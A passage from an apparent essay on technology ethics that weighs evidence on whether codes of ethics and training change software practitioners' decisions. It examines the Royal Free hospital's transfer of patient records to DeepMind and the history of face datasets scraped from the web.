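The study may have been too small to detect an effect of the code on professionals. The share of them willing to write the test-evading software was 5 percentage points higher with the code than without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 points lower to 24 points higher. The result is therefore compatible with the code deterring about one professional in eight, having no effect, or making more of them willing to write the software.

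If the code changed the decisions of 10 in every 100 professionals on a question that otherwise divided them evenly, a study with groups of 49 and 56 would detect the effect less than one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would require nearly 400 people in each group. An effect of that size would be well worth having, since reading a code takes minutes. The experiment is evidence against very large effects, because it would probably have detected a change in 30 of every 100 decisions.

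The researchers analysed students and professionals separately. Combining them produces one suggestive gap, in the vignette about a responsibility to report. There, 18% of those who saw the code chose the second option, compared with 32% of the control group. On its own, this gap would be just statistically significant. But with 11 vignettes, chance alone would produce at least one gap this unlikely in about a third of studies, so the result justifies little more than running a larger experiment.

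The control group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment compared the code with a bare mention of ethical standards. It cannot show how either would affect a team that never discusses ethics. About 38% of participants already knew that the ACM had a code, which may have narrowed the difference further.

The result also doesn't show why the code made no visible difference. In the Waymo vignette, most people already agreed with the code. In the vignettes that divided people, its wording may have been too general to settle the question, which would be a fault in the text rather than in its readers.

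Answers to vignettes also differ from conduct at work. Someone reading a vignette knows there is a decision to make and sees the options, whereas a developer at work may not notice a decision at all. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a paper on computer science students' job searches, draws on research into how people drift into wrongdoing through euphemisms and seemingly minor steps. Volkswagen's engineers did not face a single choice between honest software and a worldwide fraud. Some raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities, and a vignette that offers only two actions can easily miss such a course between refusing and complying. People may also describe themselves as more principled than they are, but 40% of the professionals said they would write the test-evading software, so many were not simply giving the respectable answer.

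The experiment tested a much weaker use of the code than the ACM recommends. Participants read the code once, for a fictional company, and nobody would hold them to it. The ACM calls its booklet containing the code and worked examples "just the starting point" and urges professionals to develop skill in ethical analysis. Training would have given participants practice in using the code. Enforcement, which determined whether codes had an effect in the meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites, would have given them a reason to follow it even when they disagreed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect.

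### How others have cited the result

In Hagendorff's summary, the main finding was that the effectiveness of ethical codes "is almost zero" and that they do not change the behaviour of technology professionals. The experiment tested only one code, and it did not estimate such a figure or observe behaviour. Hagendorff also doubts AI guidelines for reasons that do not depend on the experiment, such as commercial pressure and weak enforcement.

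It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that summarises software research, asked what could produce ethical decisions "if a code of ethics does not", and pointed to the study's finding about news stories. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the test-evading software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would. The difference is statistically significant, and teaching with such stories may well be a good idea. But the researchers did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. Only one professional mentioned it, so the finding is based only on the students.

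The researchers have mostly been more careful. In a press release from NC State (2018), where they did the work, Murphy-Hill said they were "unable to find any effect". *Towards Ethical Data-Driven Software*, a review of research on ethics in software that Smith later co-wrote with Johnson, cites the experiment as showing that merely having a code "may not be enough", which fits the evidence.

### Later experiments

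Few experiments have followed. Johnson and Smith found many proposed tools and frameworks for ethical software but only a handful of tests with users. In one, researchers gave five student projects a decision-making method from business ethics and concluded that having it affected how much the students considered ethics, even when they didn't want to use it. Five projects are too few to usefully estimate the size of the effect.

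Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) ran the closest successor to the ACM experiment, reported in *Codes of ethics in IT*. They randomly assigned 225 information technology students and professionals to either a control group or a multimedia presentation of the ACM's 2018 code, then asked about ethical dilemmas and how participants saw their own morals. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The trial was larger than the earlier one but still fairly small. With groups of equal size, the margin of error for the difference between them on an evenly divided question would be about 13 percentage points either way. Still, two null results make it less likely that showing people a code has a big effect. The researchers call their presentation passive and recommend testing more active methods.

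*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2020) measured what people built instead of what they said they would do. About 400 AI engineers each wrote an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data, awareness of bias and technical knowledge of AI ethics, then checked 8.2 million predictions against the actual performance of 20,000 people. Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. A third of the benefit of better data came about because engineers who had it worked harder and responded more to incentives. Telling the hiring team to be fair would therefore do little if its only data were prejudiced managers' ratings. However, the experiment covered only one task.

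Evidence on formal training comes mostly from surveys. In *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, Goldenkoff and Cech describe a survey of over 500 working engineers. Those who had studied ethics and public welfare were 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52% more likely to have taken action. If both figures refer to all the engineers, much of the difference in action follows from the difference in noticing, and trained engineers who noticed an issue were only about 17% more likely to act on it (1.52 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.17). The engineers reported on themselves, and those who took ethics courses may have cared more about ethics to begin with.

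Training may also have unwelcome effects. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) examined how computing ethics training relates to people's attitudes. People with training felt more effective and saw institutions as more responsive (regression coefficients of 0.30 and 0.27, where 0 means no association). They also leaned more towards techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can fix social problems (0.17). If the training caused this, it may be teaching some students to treat ethical problems as engineering problems. However, the survey cannot establish causation, and it measured attitudes rather than decisions.

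### Practical wisdom

Some people conclude that practitioners need practical wisdom more than rules. Aristotle observed that young people can excel at geometry without being practically wise, because practical wisdom concerns particulars, which people learn through experience.

Suppose an employer asks the hiring team to rank applicants partly by how far away they live. The ACM code does not mention commuting. Someone has to notice that distance can stand in for race in a segregated city, ask why the employer wants it, and judge whether the reason is good enough. It might be for hospital staff who must arrive within 20 minutes in an emergency. The ACM could add a rule about distance, but no code can anticipate every such request, so developers would still need judgement. If they learn it as trainee doctors do, by working through cases with experienced colleagues, the null results are unsurprising,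 because reading a code would not teach it. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, 2022) also favours moving from codes of conduct to ethical deliberation.

Critics object that this puts the burden on individuals. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews in which engineers readily identified risks and named safeguards they wanted but felt unable to introduce. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, concluded that "training the individual engineer harder is not going to make the difference". If an employer sends its developers on an ethics course but gives them no time or authority to act, the main effect is to shift blame onto them.

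The objection is a strong argument against using training as a substitute for organisational change, but it does not show that judgement is unnecessary. Engineers who can name unfair decisions as a risk may still not know what to do about commuting distance, and more authority would not help them work it out. Rules are also useful because a rejected applicant can complain that a company broke a published rule, but can hardly appeal on the ground that its developers were unwise.

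### The tasks practitioners find hardest

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes three-hour sessions that try to teach part of this judgement through cases. Participants identify the ethical issues in a project and match them to the seven requirements in the European Commission's assessment list. They then choose technical or organisational measures, with a limit of eight so that they have to set priorities, and look for tensions between the requirements. In one exercise, a driverless taxi offers to collect an elderly patient at a hospital's main entrance, where it blocks an ambulance for two minutes until a remote operator moves it. The group has to decide what the company should change.

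The framework responds to a 2026 survey by Evans and Maris, in which respondents were more confident about some tasks than others. They reported particular difficulty translating ethics requirements into design measures, a task close to specification. They wanted to learn by doing, with realistic cases and concrete tools. Prégent and Grinbaum give no percentages from the survey, so it is unclear how much confidence differed between tasks.

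Practitioners can also feel confident without being competent. Prégent and Grinbaum write that practitioners may feel fairly confident about recognising which requirements are relevant, yet participants in the early sessions had trouble matching issues to requirements. Technical experts sometimes focused on one technical problem and neglected the rest, while participants with legal backgrounds went quickly to privacy and discrimination. These participants were not the survey's respondents, and the trainers observed them only informally. Still, a survey of confidence can easily miss such a weakness, because a developer who overlooks a problem has no reason to feel unsure about it.

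The trainers ran 11 pilot sessions with more than 400 people, including 250 engineering students on a single course day or series in France. Only one session, with 15 participants, was specifically for AI researchers, engineers and developers. Prégent and Grinbaum did not measure what anyone learned, and they leave the question of whether the training helps people design better systems to future work.

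## Google DeepMind and the Royal Free hospital's patient records

Practitioners with good intentions can still misjudge what the law and the public require of a project. In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals for the National Health Service (NHS), gave identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to Google's AI company DeepMind. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that warns doctors of kidney injury. The doctors and engineers wanted to prevent deaths, and they believed patients had implicitly consented. The data protection regulator later found the trust had broken the law.

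### How the records reached DeepMind

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors detect it partly from rising blood levels of creatinine, a waste product. Google and DeepMind told a research ethics committee that the condition was associated with up to 100,000 deaths a year in British hospitals, and that the right care could prevent up to 30% of these deaths.

*Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor* (Williams, 2023), a High Court ruling on a claim by patients, gives the fullest chronology. That chronology relies largely on evidence from Cían Hughes, a doctor who helped to develop Streams. University College London had been working on a detection system with data from the trust. When that project ended in 2015, the university and the trust approached DeepMind.

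The trust signed an agreement with Google on 29 September 2015. The trust remained the data controller, the organisation legally responsible for what happens to the records. DeepMind was a processor, which may act only on the controller's instructions. The agreement covered kidney alerts and a wider project to spot deteriorating patients with many other conditions.

In October the trust redirected the university's live data feed to DeepMind, because that was easier than closing it and opening a new one. It also sent up to four years of past records, which could include names, addresses, admissions, test results, diagnosis codes and sometimes a clinician's notes. Nobody told the patients or gave them a chance to opt out.

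DeepMind was still writing the app at the time, and its engineers used data from invented patients. Clinicians used real records to compare the app's findings with their own in several rounds of testing between December 2015 and December 2016. Hughes estimated that these tests involved the records of 200 to 300 kidney patients. If so, DeepMind held the records of more than 5,000 other patients for each patient whose record was opened.

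Streams used no AI to produce its alerts, only a decision tree that the NHS had already told hospitals to use. DeepMind hoped to improve on it with machine learning, and the ethics committee approved that research in November 2015, but Google and DeepMind say they never pursued the research. The dispute is over who received the records and for what purpose, so the case is more about data ethics than AI ethics.

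*New Scientist* revealed the extent of the data sharing in 2016, as Verdict recounts. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, opened an investigation. Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, also began asking questions. The holder of that post advises the health service on confidentiality but cannot make legal rulings. Streams went live in February 2017, before the ICO had finished its investigation.

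### Direct care and implied consent

Doctors owe patients a duty of confidence and usually need their consent to share records that identify them. For routine sharing, such as a laboratory reporting a blood test to a ward, the NHS relies on implied consent instead of asking each time. Patients who come for treatment expect the people treating them to see the relevant records, so staff may assume consent unless the patient objects.

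Implied consent covers only direct care. Caldicott (2016), in *Request for information*, repeats a 2013 review's definition of direct care. The definition covers activities to prevent, investigate or treat the illness of "an identified individual", as well as local audits of the quality of care, but not research.

The trust set out its reasoning in a letter to Caldicott, *Request for information* (2016). Clinicians would use Streams at the bedside to treat particular patients, which is direct care. They needed long histories because an earlier kidney injury or a transplant changes the treatment, and a hospital cannot know in advance who will arrive. The trust also had to test any new clinical system on live data before doctors could rely on it. If treating patients with the app was direct care, and the app needed both the records and the tests, then transferring the records and running the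 tests seemed to be direct care as well.

Caldicott rejected the last step. The National Data Guardian's *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016) says that developing new technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will provide it. Doctors could not rely on Streams until the trust approved it, so before then the records in it were not helping to treat the patients they described. Caldicott later wrote that any part the app played in care during testing was "limited and secondary to the purpose of the data transfer", as the National Data Guardian (2018) recalled in a letter to the ICO. The trust's reasoning is also too broad. Nearly all medical research aims to treat somebody eventually, so most of it would count as direct care and need no one's explicit consent.

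The trust's descriptions of the tests did not help its case. In July 2016 it told Caldicott that the tests focused on "refining the design and functionality" of the app, which sounds like development. In December Powis (2016), the trust's medical director, wrote that staff had used identifiable data only to test the app before deployment, never to develop it, and apologised if earlier letters had been unclear. Caldicott did not think this distinction made the trust's argument valid.

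Another legal route was section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which allows organisations to share confidential medical information without consent in specific circumstances. The trust did not use it (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024, *Prismall v Google UK Ltd*).

The rules could have been clearer. In July 2016, a panel of unpaid independent reviewers appointed by DeepMind wrote to Caldicott that the definition of direct care left "an unhelpful grey area". They suggested a third category for projects like Streams, with stronger requirements such as notifying patients. Caldicott replied that a recent review had heard no evidence that the definition needed clarifying. In *Common law duty of confidentiality*, Denham (2018), then Information Commissioner, knew of no guidance that specifically told health organisations how to respect the duty of confidence when introducing technology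 like Streams.

So the text is partly to blame. But a team that is unsure whether the rules allow a transfer can ask before it moves the data, and the trust and DeepMind met Caldicott's panel only in May 2016, seven months after the transfer.

### The Information Commissioner's finding

On 3 July 2017 the ICO found that the Royal Free trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act 1998. It made no such finding against DeepMind, because the trust was the data controller. Mishcon de Reya's *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017) describes breaches of four of the Act's eight principles. The trust had told patients too little about the processing and had no proper legal basis for it. It had supplied more records than the tests required. Patients who did not know about the project could not exercise their right to object. The contract did too little to limit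 DeepMind to the minimum data and a narrow purpose.

The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), a press release, lists what the trust had to undertake:

- establish a proper legal basis for the project and for future trials;
- set out how it would respect its duty of confidence in future trials;
- complete a privacy impact assessment, with steps to inform patients;
- commission an outside audit of the trial and share the results with the ICO.

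The ICO did not fine the trust or stop it from using Streams. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that later represented patients suing Google, had thought a fine close to the £500,000 maximum was possible. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) explains that a fine was unlikely because it required a breach of a kind likely to cause substantial damage or distress, which would have been hard to show. The trust completed its undertakings, and the ICO closed the case in July 2019.

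### What patients expected

The finding concerned law that already existed in 2015, so this was not a case of values or laws changing after a project began. On the day of the ICO's announcement, DeepMind's Suleyman and King (2017) admitted in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned* that the company had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data, as well as people's possible fears about a well-known technology company working in health. They said it had thought of Streams as "technology for clinicians" and paid too little attention to patients and the public.

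Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum, explains this second mistake. Under the theory, privacy means that information moves according to the norms of the social setting in which people shared it, not that it stays secret. Those norms depend on who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and the terms on which it moves. A change in any one of these can breach the norms, even if nobody leaks or steals anything.

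| | Ordinary treatment | The transfer to DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the information is about | A patient whom the hospital is treating | About 1.6 million past and present patients, including some who had died |
| Sender | A ward or laboratory | The trust |
| Recipient | The clinicians treating the patient | A company that belongs to Google |
| Kind of information | Whatever bears on the illness | Up to four years of admissions, tests and diagnoses |
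| Terms | In confidence, for that patient's care | In confidence, to prepare and test an app, without telling patients |

DeepMind encrypted the records and kept them apart from Google's other data. These measures protected the records from outsiders but changed nothing in the right-hand column. Denham made a similar point, without the theory, in her letter to the trust, which Digital Health quotes. She wrote that someone who had gone to an emergency department would not expect a third party to have access to their data to test a mobile app.

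For Nissenbaum, a new flow of information that breaches a norm may still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one. Hospitals exist to treat people, so a defender of Streams could argue that patients' expectations were out of date. That argument might justify giving records to a company for a working app. It is a much weaker justification for sending them more than a year early, or for not telling patients, since the alerts would have worked just as well if patients had known.

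A team can misread the law without misreading what patients expect, and the reverse. If the trust had obtained approval under section 251, sharing the records without consent could have been lawful, but a patient who learned of it from a magazine might still have been shocked. Posters in the waiting rooms would have reduced the shock, but they would not have fixed the contract or shown that DeepMind needed 1.6 million records. The two mistakes overlap because the duty of confidence depends partly on what a patient can reasonably expect. However, judges and regulators decide what is reasonable, and they can do so without measuring how many of the 1.6 million patients would have minded.

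The same disagreement came back in the audit. Linklaters, the law firm that carried it out, concluded in May 2018 that the trust had not breached its duty of confidence, arguing that there is no breach if the disclosure would not trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. Caldicott objected that this test takes the professional's point of view instead of the patient's. The main case behind the test dealt with anonymised information and dated from before the Human Rights Act came into force, and later courts had moved towards the patient's reasonable expectations. Caldicott's objection seems right, and it applies to the original project too, because a clinician who knows what an app is for and badly wants it is poorly placed to judge what will surprise a former patient.

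### The case for Streams

The people who wanted Streams had good reasons. Without it, clinicians had to collect information from several of the trust's systems to judge whether a patient was at risk. Suleyman and King reported that nurses were saving up to two hours a day within weeks of the launch, though that is the company's own figure. Hughes counted about 52,000 alerts, but that number does not measure how many patients benefited. Researchers who evaluated the app in use found that staff recognised kidney injury sooner, but found no clear improvement in patients' recovery. Even Caldicott welcomed the evidence that Streams helped clinicians, but she doubted that it was proportionate to use so many people's records for a system that would help relatively few of them.

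Williams accepted more of the legal defence than the regulators had. The clinicians who tested Streams were already treating the patients involved and could see the same records on existing systems, so Williams considered this small test "clearly an aspect of direct care". In Williams's view, loading the other patients' records shortly before the launch would also have been direct care, because the app could not run without them. But the trust sent those records about 16 months before the launch, when the plans may have included the wider project. Williams thought it at least arguable that the early transfer, and some of the storage that followed, fell outside direct care.

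On this view, much of the trouble came from poor timing. DeepMind could have finished the app using invented patient records and received the real ones when it needed them, though better timing alone would not have informed patients. However, Williams was deciding only whether the claim was bound to fail, and accepted Hughes's account of the tests because nothing before the court contradicted it. The Court of Appeal later left open the exact limits of direct care.

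### Why the patients' claim failed

Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free Hospital, sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of the 1.6 million patients whose records the hospital had shared with DeepMind. The High Court dismissed the claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024.

Prismall had brought a representative action, in which one person sues on behalf of many who need not take part. English procedure allows this only if they all have "the same interest" in the claim. Both sides accepted that this meant each of the 1.6 million needed a realistic prospect of winning. The courts therefore had to ignore whatever made some claims stronger, such as a record of a sensitive illness, and assess the weakest claim that anyone in the group might have.

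Sharp and colleagues give the example of a patient who goes to Chase Farm, one of the trust's hospitals, with a suspected broken leg. The doctor finds only a bruise and gives the patient a painkiller, and the patient posts all of this on social media. If the hospital's record contains nothing more, the patient has no reasonable expectation of privacy in it. The disclosure would also be too minor to meet the minimum level of seriousness the law requires. If even one person in the group might be in this position, the claim fails for everybody.

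The judges stressed that they were not deciding whether any patient had a valid claim. Both sides accepted that individual patients might still sue and win, if it was not too late. In its defence, Google had cited press interviews in which Prismall and another patient discussed their treatment to inform the public. The judges called this argument "not an attractive one" from a company that had taken large quantities of patient data without the patients' knowledge.

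The failure of such a claim is weak evidence about whether the records were used appropriately. The ICO had asked how the trust treated the records as a whole, whereas the courts asked whether the person with the least to complain about could win compensation, so the trust could fail the ICO's test and still defeat the claim. Each person's claim must meet the seriousness threshold separately, and Williams held that the number of people involved did not strengthen the case. An organisation could therefore intrude slightly on a million people and owe none of them money, but anyone judging its ethics would want to consider how many people were affected. Likewise, a victory for Prismall would not have proved that the trust should never have built the app with DeepMind.

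### The principles the team could have claimed

The trust and DeepMind could sincerely have claimed to meet most of the principles in a typical ethics guideline. They were trying to do good. They wanted to avoid harm, and the trust argued that an incomplete history on the screen could endanger a patient. They took security seriously, and clinicians kept control of treatment. They also thought they had respected autonomy, because they believed patients had given implied consent.

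Even the word "transparency" was broad enough to cover very different amounts of disclosure, as it was in the guidelines that Ryan and Stahl compared. The trust told Caldicott in July 2016 that it was "strongly committed" to transparency. According to *Your attendance at the National Data Guardian’s Panel* (Caldicott, 2016), the trust's website said that it shared information with outside organisations to provide care, but did not mention DeepMind.

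More specific principles did not prevent the mistake either. Since 1997 the NHS has had confidentiality principles from a committee that Caldicott chaired. One is to use the minimum necessary identifiable information, which is much more specific than "respect privacy". The trust judged the transfer "both necessary and proportionate", but the ICO was not persuaded. Someone still has to decide what is necessary, and people eager to build a tool will tend to conclude that they need the data.

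An outside view could have corrected this, but the outsiders involved did not provide one. The research ethics committee approved a different study, after the transfer had begun. The clinicians worked outside DeepMind but shared its aim. The law firm Linklaters came later and took the clinician's point of view.

DeepMind's independent reviewers did better. They recognised that the claim of direct care was doubtful after medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records, raised the issue with them. But they did not write to Caldicott until nine months after the agreement. Suleyman and King say that DeepMind invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism", which is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' statement in July 2016 that they had been asked "recently".

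Before any records moved, the project needed people who would look at it as a patient might and others who knew the confidentiality rules, all with enough authority to delay the transfer. In an afternoon, a dozen former patients would probably have asked the question that Denham later asked about the emergency department. They would not have settled the legal questions, but the trust could have consulted Caldicott's panel or the ICO about those.

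A form that asks about law and public views might have prompted the team to seek this advice. The trust did complete such a form, a privacy impact assessment, but the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case* criticises the trust for doing so only after DeepMind had the records.

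## Face photographs collected for recognition research

The Royal Free trust misread existing law, whereas the researchers who built face datasets worked while the law and public expectations were changing. At first they photographed volunteers. Later they collected millions of face photographs from the web without asking permission, and around 2019 some of them began to withdraw their datasets. They may have acted on the accepted values of their time, or neglected values their field already had. The answer affects how much blame they deserve and what they could have learned from a guideline.

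### From photo sessions to web searches

A face dataset is a collection of photographs, often labelled with people's names, that researchers use to train or test recognition software. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) surveyed 133 datasets from 1976 to 2019 and divided their history into four periods. Its breakdown by period covers 120 of them.

| Period | Datasets | Average number of images | What opened the period |
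|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 5 | 2,032 | The first experiments, in 1964 |
| 1996–2006 | 37 | 11,250 | FERET, the first very large face dataset for researchers |
| 2007–2013 | 33 | 46,308 | Labeled Faces in the Wild, the first from the web |
| 2014–2019 | 45 | 2,620,489 | DeepFace, Facebook's recognition model |

Early researchers had to recruit models and photographers, control the lighting and label the pictures by hand. The US Department of Defense and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put $6.5 million into FERET, a dataset that grew to 14,126 images of 1,199 people, so each image cost up to about $460. Papers from this time often recorded that the subjects had consented. The report on a government test in 2000 described its subjects as unpaid volunteers who knew the purpose of the study.

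Software that worked on posed faces failed when the light changed or the person wore a scarf, so researchers wanted more varied pictures. The dataset Labeled Faces in the Wild supplied them in 2007. It held 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people, mostly celebrities and public figures, according to *Diversity in Faces* (2019), IBM's paper on its own face dataset. Other teams then took pictures from Google's image search, Flickr and YouTube.

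In 2014 Facebook trained DeepFace on four million images from its users' profiles. The model scored 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, making 27% fewer errors than the previous best. It relied on deep learning, which improves with more data, and researchers could not photograph millions of people in a studio. The largest dataset in Raji and Fried's survey has 50 million images. Some teams filmed passers-by instead of using existing photographs. One team added children to Labeled Faces in the Wild by searching for words such as "baby" and "kid". Raji and Fried say that such datasets were rarely collected with even the parents' consent.

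Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that in the same survey, the share of datasets with the subjects' consent fell from over 86% in the second period to 8.7% in the fourth. These percentages give each dataset equal weight, although a single government test accounts for 14.4 million of the 17.7 million people in the survey. An early version of that test used photographs from Mexican visa applications, and other government collections used police mugshots. Asking for consent was therefore common early on among researchers who ran photo sessions, but the practice never covered everyone whose face ended up in a dataset.

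### Why a public photograph seemed free to use

Many of the Flickr photographs carried a Creative Commons licence, a standard form in which the copyright holder, usually the photographer, allows others to copy and reuse a work. If a wedding photographer uploads pictures under such a licence, a company may copy them even though the guests have not agreed to anything. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) write in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* that many developers mistakenly assume these licences resolve privacy concerns.

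Researchers had other reasons to think they needed no permission. US federal rules exempt much research on publicly available information from full ethical review, so a university ethics board might well have told researchers who asked that they didn't need consent. Some teams also took precautions, such as sharing links instead of image files, requiring users to agree to terms, or collecting only public figures' photographs. These measures limited copying and spared some private individuals, but public figures who pose for the press have not agreed to let software measure their faces.

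Some datasets are also so large that getting everyone's consent would be impossible (Tech Brew, 2021), but that is as much a reason to build a smaller dataset as to skip consent.

### The withdrawals

In 2019 the artist Adam Harvey and the programmer Jules LaPlace published MegaPixels, a website that traced where face datasets had gone. Harvey charted 29 datasets and about 900 research projects that used them. The journal *Nature* reported that many of the datasets had helped test and improve commercial surveillance products, and that companies that worked on military projects in China had cited some of them. KIM HfG Karlsruhe, a research group where Harvey was a fellow, quotes the *Nature* report.

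The DukeMTMC dataset came from eight cameras that filmed people on Duke University's campus in 2014 without their consent. It went offline on 2 June 2019, after MegaPixels and the *Financial Times* drew attention to it, according to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020). Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of web photographs, at about the same time. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew Tiny Images in 2020 after an audit, *Large image datasets* (2020), which argued that everyone who assembles such a dataset should be accountable for it.

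Xiang and colleagues compared 27 datasets of people and found that the creators had revoked seven well-known ones, usually without saying why. A researcher who already had a copy could not tell from a dead link whether the problem was consent, offensive labels or an expired web address.

*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes a study of withdrawn datasets by Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan. They found that DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M were still widely available on file-sharing sites and as derivatives, which are copies that someone else has cleaned or relabelled. Papers published in the months after the withdrawal used the two datasets hundreds of times. Some of those papers probably describe experiments run before the withdrawal, since publication is slow, but that does not explain why the files remained so easy to find.

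Peng and colleagues also found 21 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that still used MS-Celeb-1M. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four in December 2022. Its researchers searched through Google because their search within GitHub found none, so the lower number may reflect the search method as much as any fall in use.

Warnings, like withdrawals, may not reach people who already have the data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document on its origins and proper uses. It includes a sample for Labeled Faces in the Wild that advises against high-stakes uses, but someone who had downloaded the photographs ten years earlier had no particular reason to read it.

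### What the law requires now

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, a year after Labeled Faces in the Wild appeared. The Act requires private companies to inform people in writing and get a written release before collecting scans of their face geometry, meaning measurements that can identify them. It excludes ordinary photographs, but courts have allowed claims over measurements that software took from photographs. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without proving further harm. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action over a tool that recognised people in users' photographs. Under a 2024 amendment, a person can recover only once from a company that scans them repeatedly in the same way.

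*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) warns that simply downloading some datasets can create legal liability. Two Illinois residents had sued Microsoft and Amazon for downloading IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset, but in 2022 a federal judge ruled for both companies because the relevant conduct had not occurred mainly in Illinois. The warning is still sensible, since a company with servers or staff in Illinois could not count on the same result.

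Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security camera footage. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. But the Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude from the ban databases that developers use only to train or test models, without identifying anyone.

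The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to have a legal basis for collecting photographs of identifiable people. If they use software to process faces to identify people, they generally need explicit consent or one of a few other grounds, which include some scientific research.

A company that indiscriminately scraped European faces to build a search engine for identifying strangers would break the law. A university that collected the same pictures to train a model might fall outside the AI Act's ban, but it would still have to comply with the GDPR. The United States has no general federal law on biometric data, so legality there depends on the state. A Creative Commons licence does not count as the subject's consent in any of these places.

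### Five kinds of value change

Value change is a change over time in the values a society recognises, how it ranks them, or what it thinks they require. The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel drew up a taxonomy of these changes because designers tended to treat values as fixed once a project had chosen them. The first version appeared in *Design for value change* (2018). *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), which van de Poel co-wrote, describes five kinds of value change.

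Informed consent was not an entirely new value for researchers who collected face photographs, in the way that sustainability was for the designers of energy technology. The Nuremberg Code required informed consent in 1947, and researchers who ran photo sessions in the 1990s asked for it.

An existing value can become newly relevant to a technology, as health did to wind turbine design after studies found that turbine noise could harm people living nearby. Privacy in web photographs is partly such a case. In 2007, software could rarely match a snapshot of a stranger to a name, so being in a dataset carried little risk. As recognition improved, the same snapshot could help someone find the person in it.

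People can also change which values they put first. Car designers once concentrated on protecting drivers and passengers and later gave more weight to pedestrians and cyclists. Developers of face datasets put size and variety ahead of consent, and some later reversed the order. Fairness complicated the choice between variety and consent. IBM built Diversity in Faces partly because existing datasets contained too narrow a range of faces, and it tried to make recognition fairer by using more people's pictures without asking them.

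The meaning of a value can also change. Van Der Weij and colleagues observe that people once thought of privacy mostly as a room of one's own and now think of it mostly as control over data. Under Nissenbaum's theory, which explained the patients' objection to the transfer of their hospital records, moving a picture from a public website can still break the norms under which the person shared it. Anyone who takes privacy to mean secrecy will instead conclude that the picture has no privacy to protect.

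Finally, people can change what a value requires in practice while its meaning and importance stay the same. The EU did this for animal welfare when it outlawed battery cages for hens, and the Illinois Act did it for privacy by requiring a written release. Much of what happened to face datasets was also a change of this kind. Researchers already accepted that people should consent to research, and the dispute was over whether this covered someone whose picture was already online.

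### Changed values or neglected ones

Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, distinguishes descriptive accounts of why people came to hold different values from normative accounts of whether the change was for the better or whether what is right can itself change. The descriptive record suggests that researchers neglected ethical practices they had once followed. Critics in 2019 were largely asking for something that researchers had done in 1996. Raji and Fried conclude that researchers paid less attention to consent as they turned to the web for more data, and that ethical practices became rarer because they had become less practical.

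The speed of these events also makes a deep change in values a less likely explanation. The social psychologist Geert Hofstede thought that cultural values normally take 50 to 100 years to change, although van de Poel cites studies that found faster shifts. Within about 25 years, asking for consent went from common to rare, and then people began to demand it again. Costs, technology and beliefs about what a photograph reveals can all change that quickly.

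Individual datasets differ a great deal, however. Labeled Faces in the Wild contains pictures of mostly famous people, collected when recognition software was weak and no accepted rule covered web photographs. DukeMTMC contains footage of students walking to class. Duke said in 2019 that the researchers had also departed from the plan its ethics board had approved, which was to film in a defined indoor space and share the data only on request. The project broke rules that applied in 2014, so criticism of it doesn't depend on later values.

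For the harder cases, van de Poel suggests treating value change as a change in justified beliefs about what is valuable. A design can then be reasonable on the evidence of its time and unacceptable once people know more, so the dataset can be judged separately from its makers. A university can stop distributing photographs from 2007 because of what recognition software can do now, without accusing anyone of having acted badly in 2007. Someone who thinks that taking faces without asking was always wrong can accept this too, and blame the earlier researchers less. But people are excused only for what they had no good reason to know, which rules out a researcher who downloaded DukeMTMC from a file-sharing site in 2020, after newspapers had reported why it was withdrawn.

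A guideline stating that a copyright licence is not the subject's consent would have corrected a real mistake, which a general call to respect privacy would not have done. Researchers would still have had an incentive to ignore it, because scraped photographs cost almost nothing.

### What researchers and the public believed

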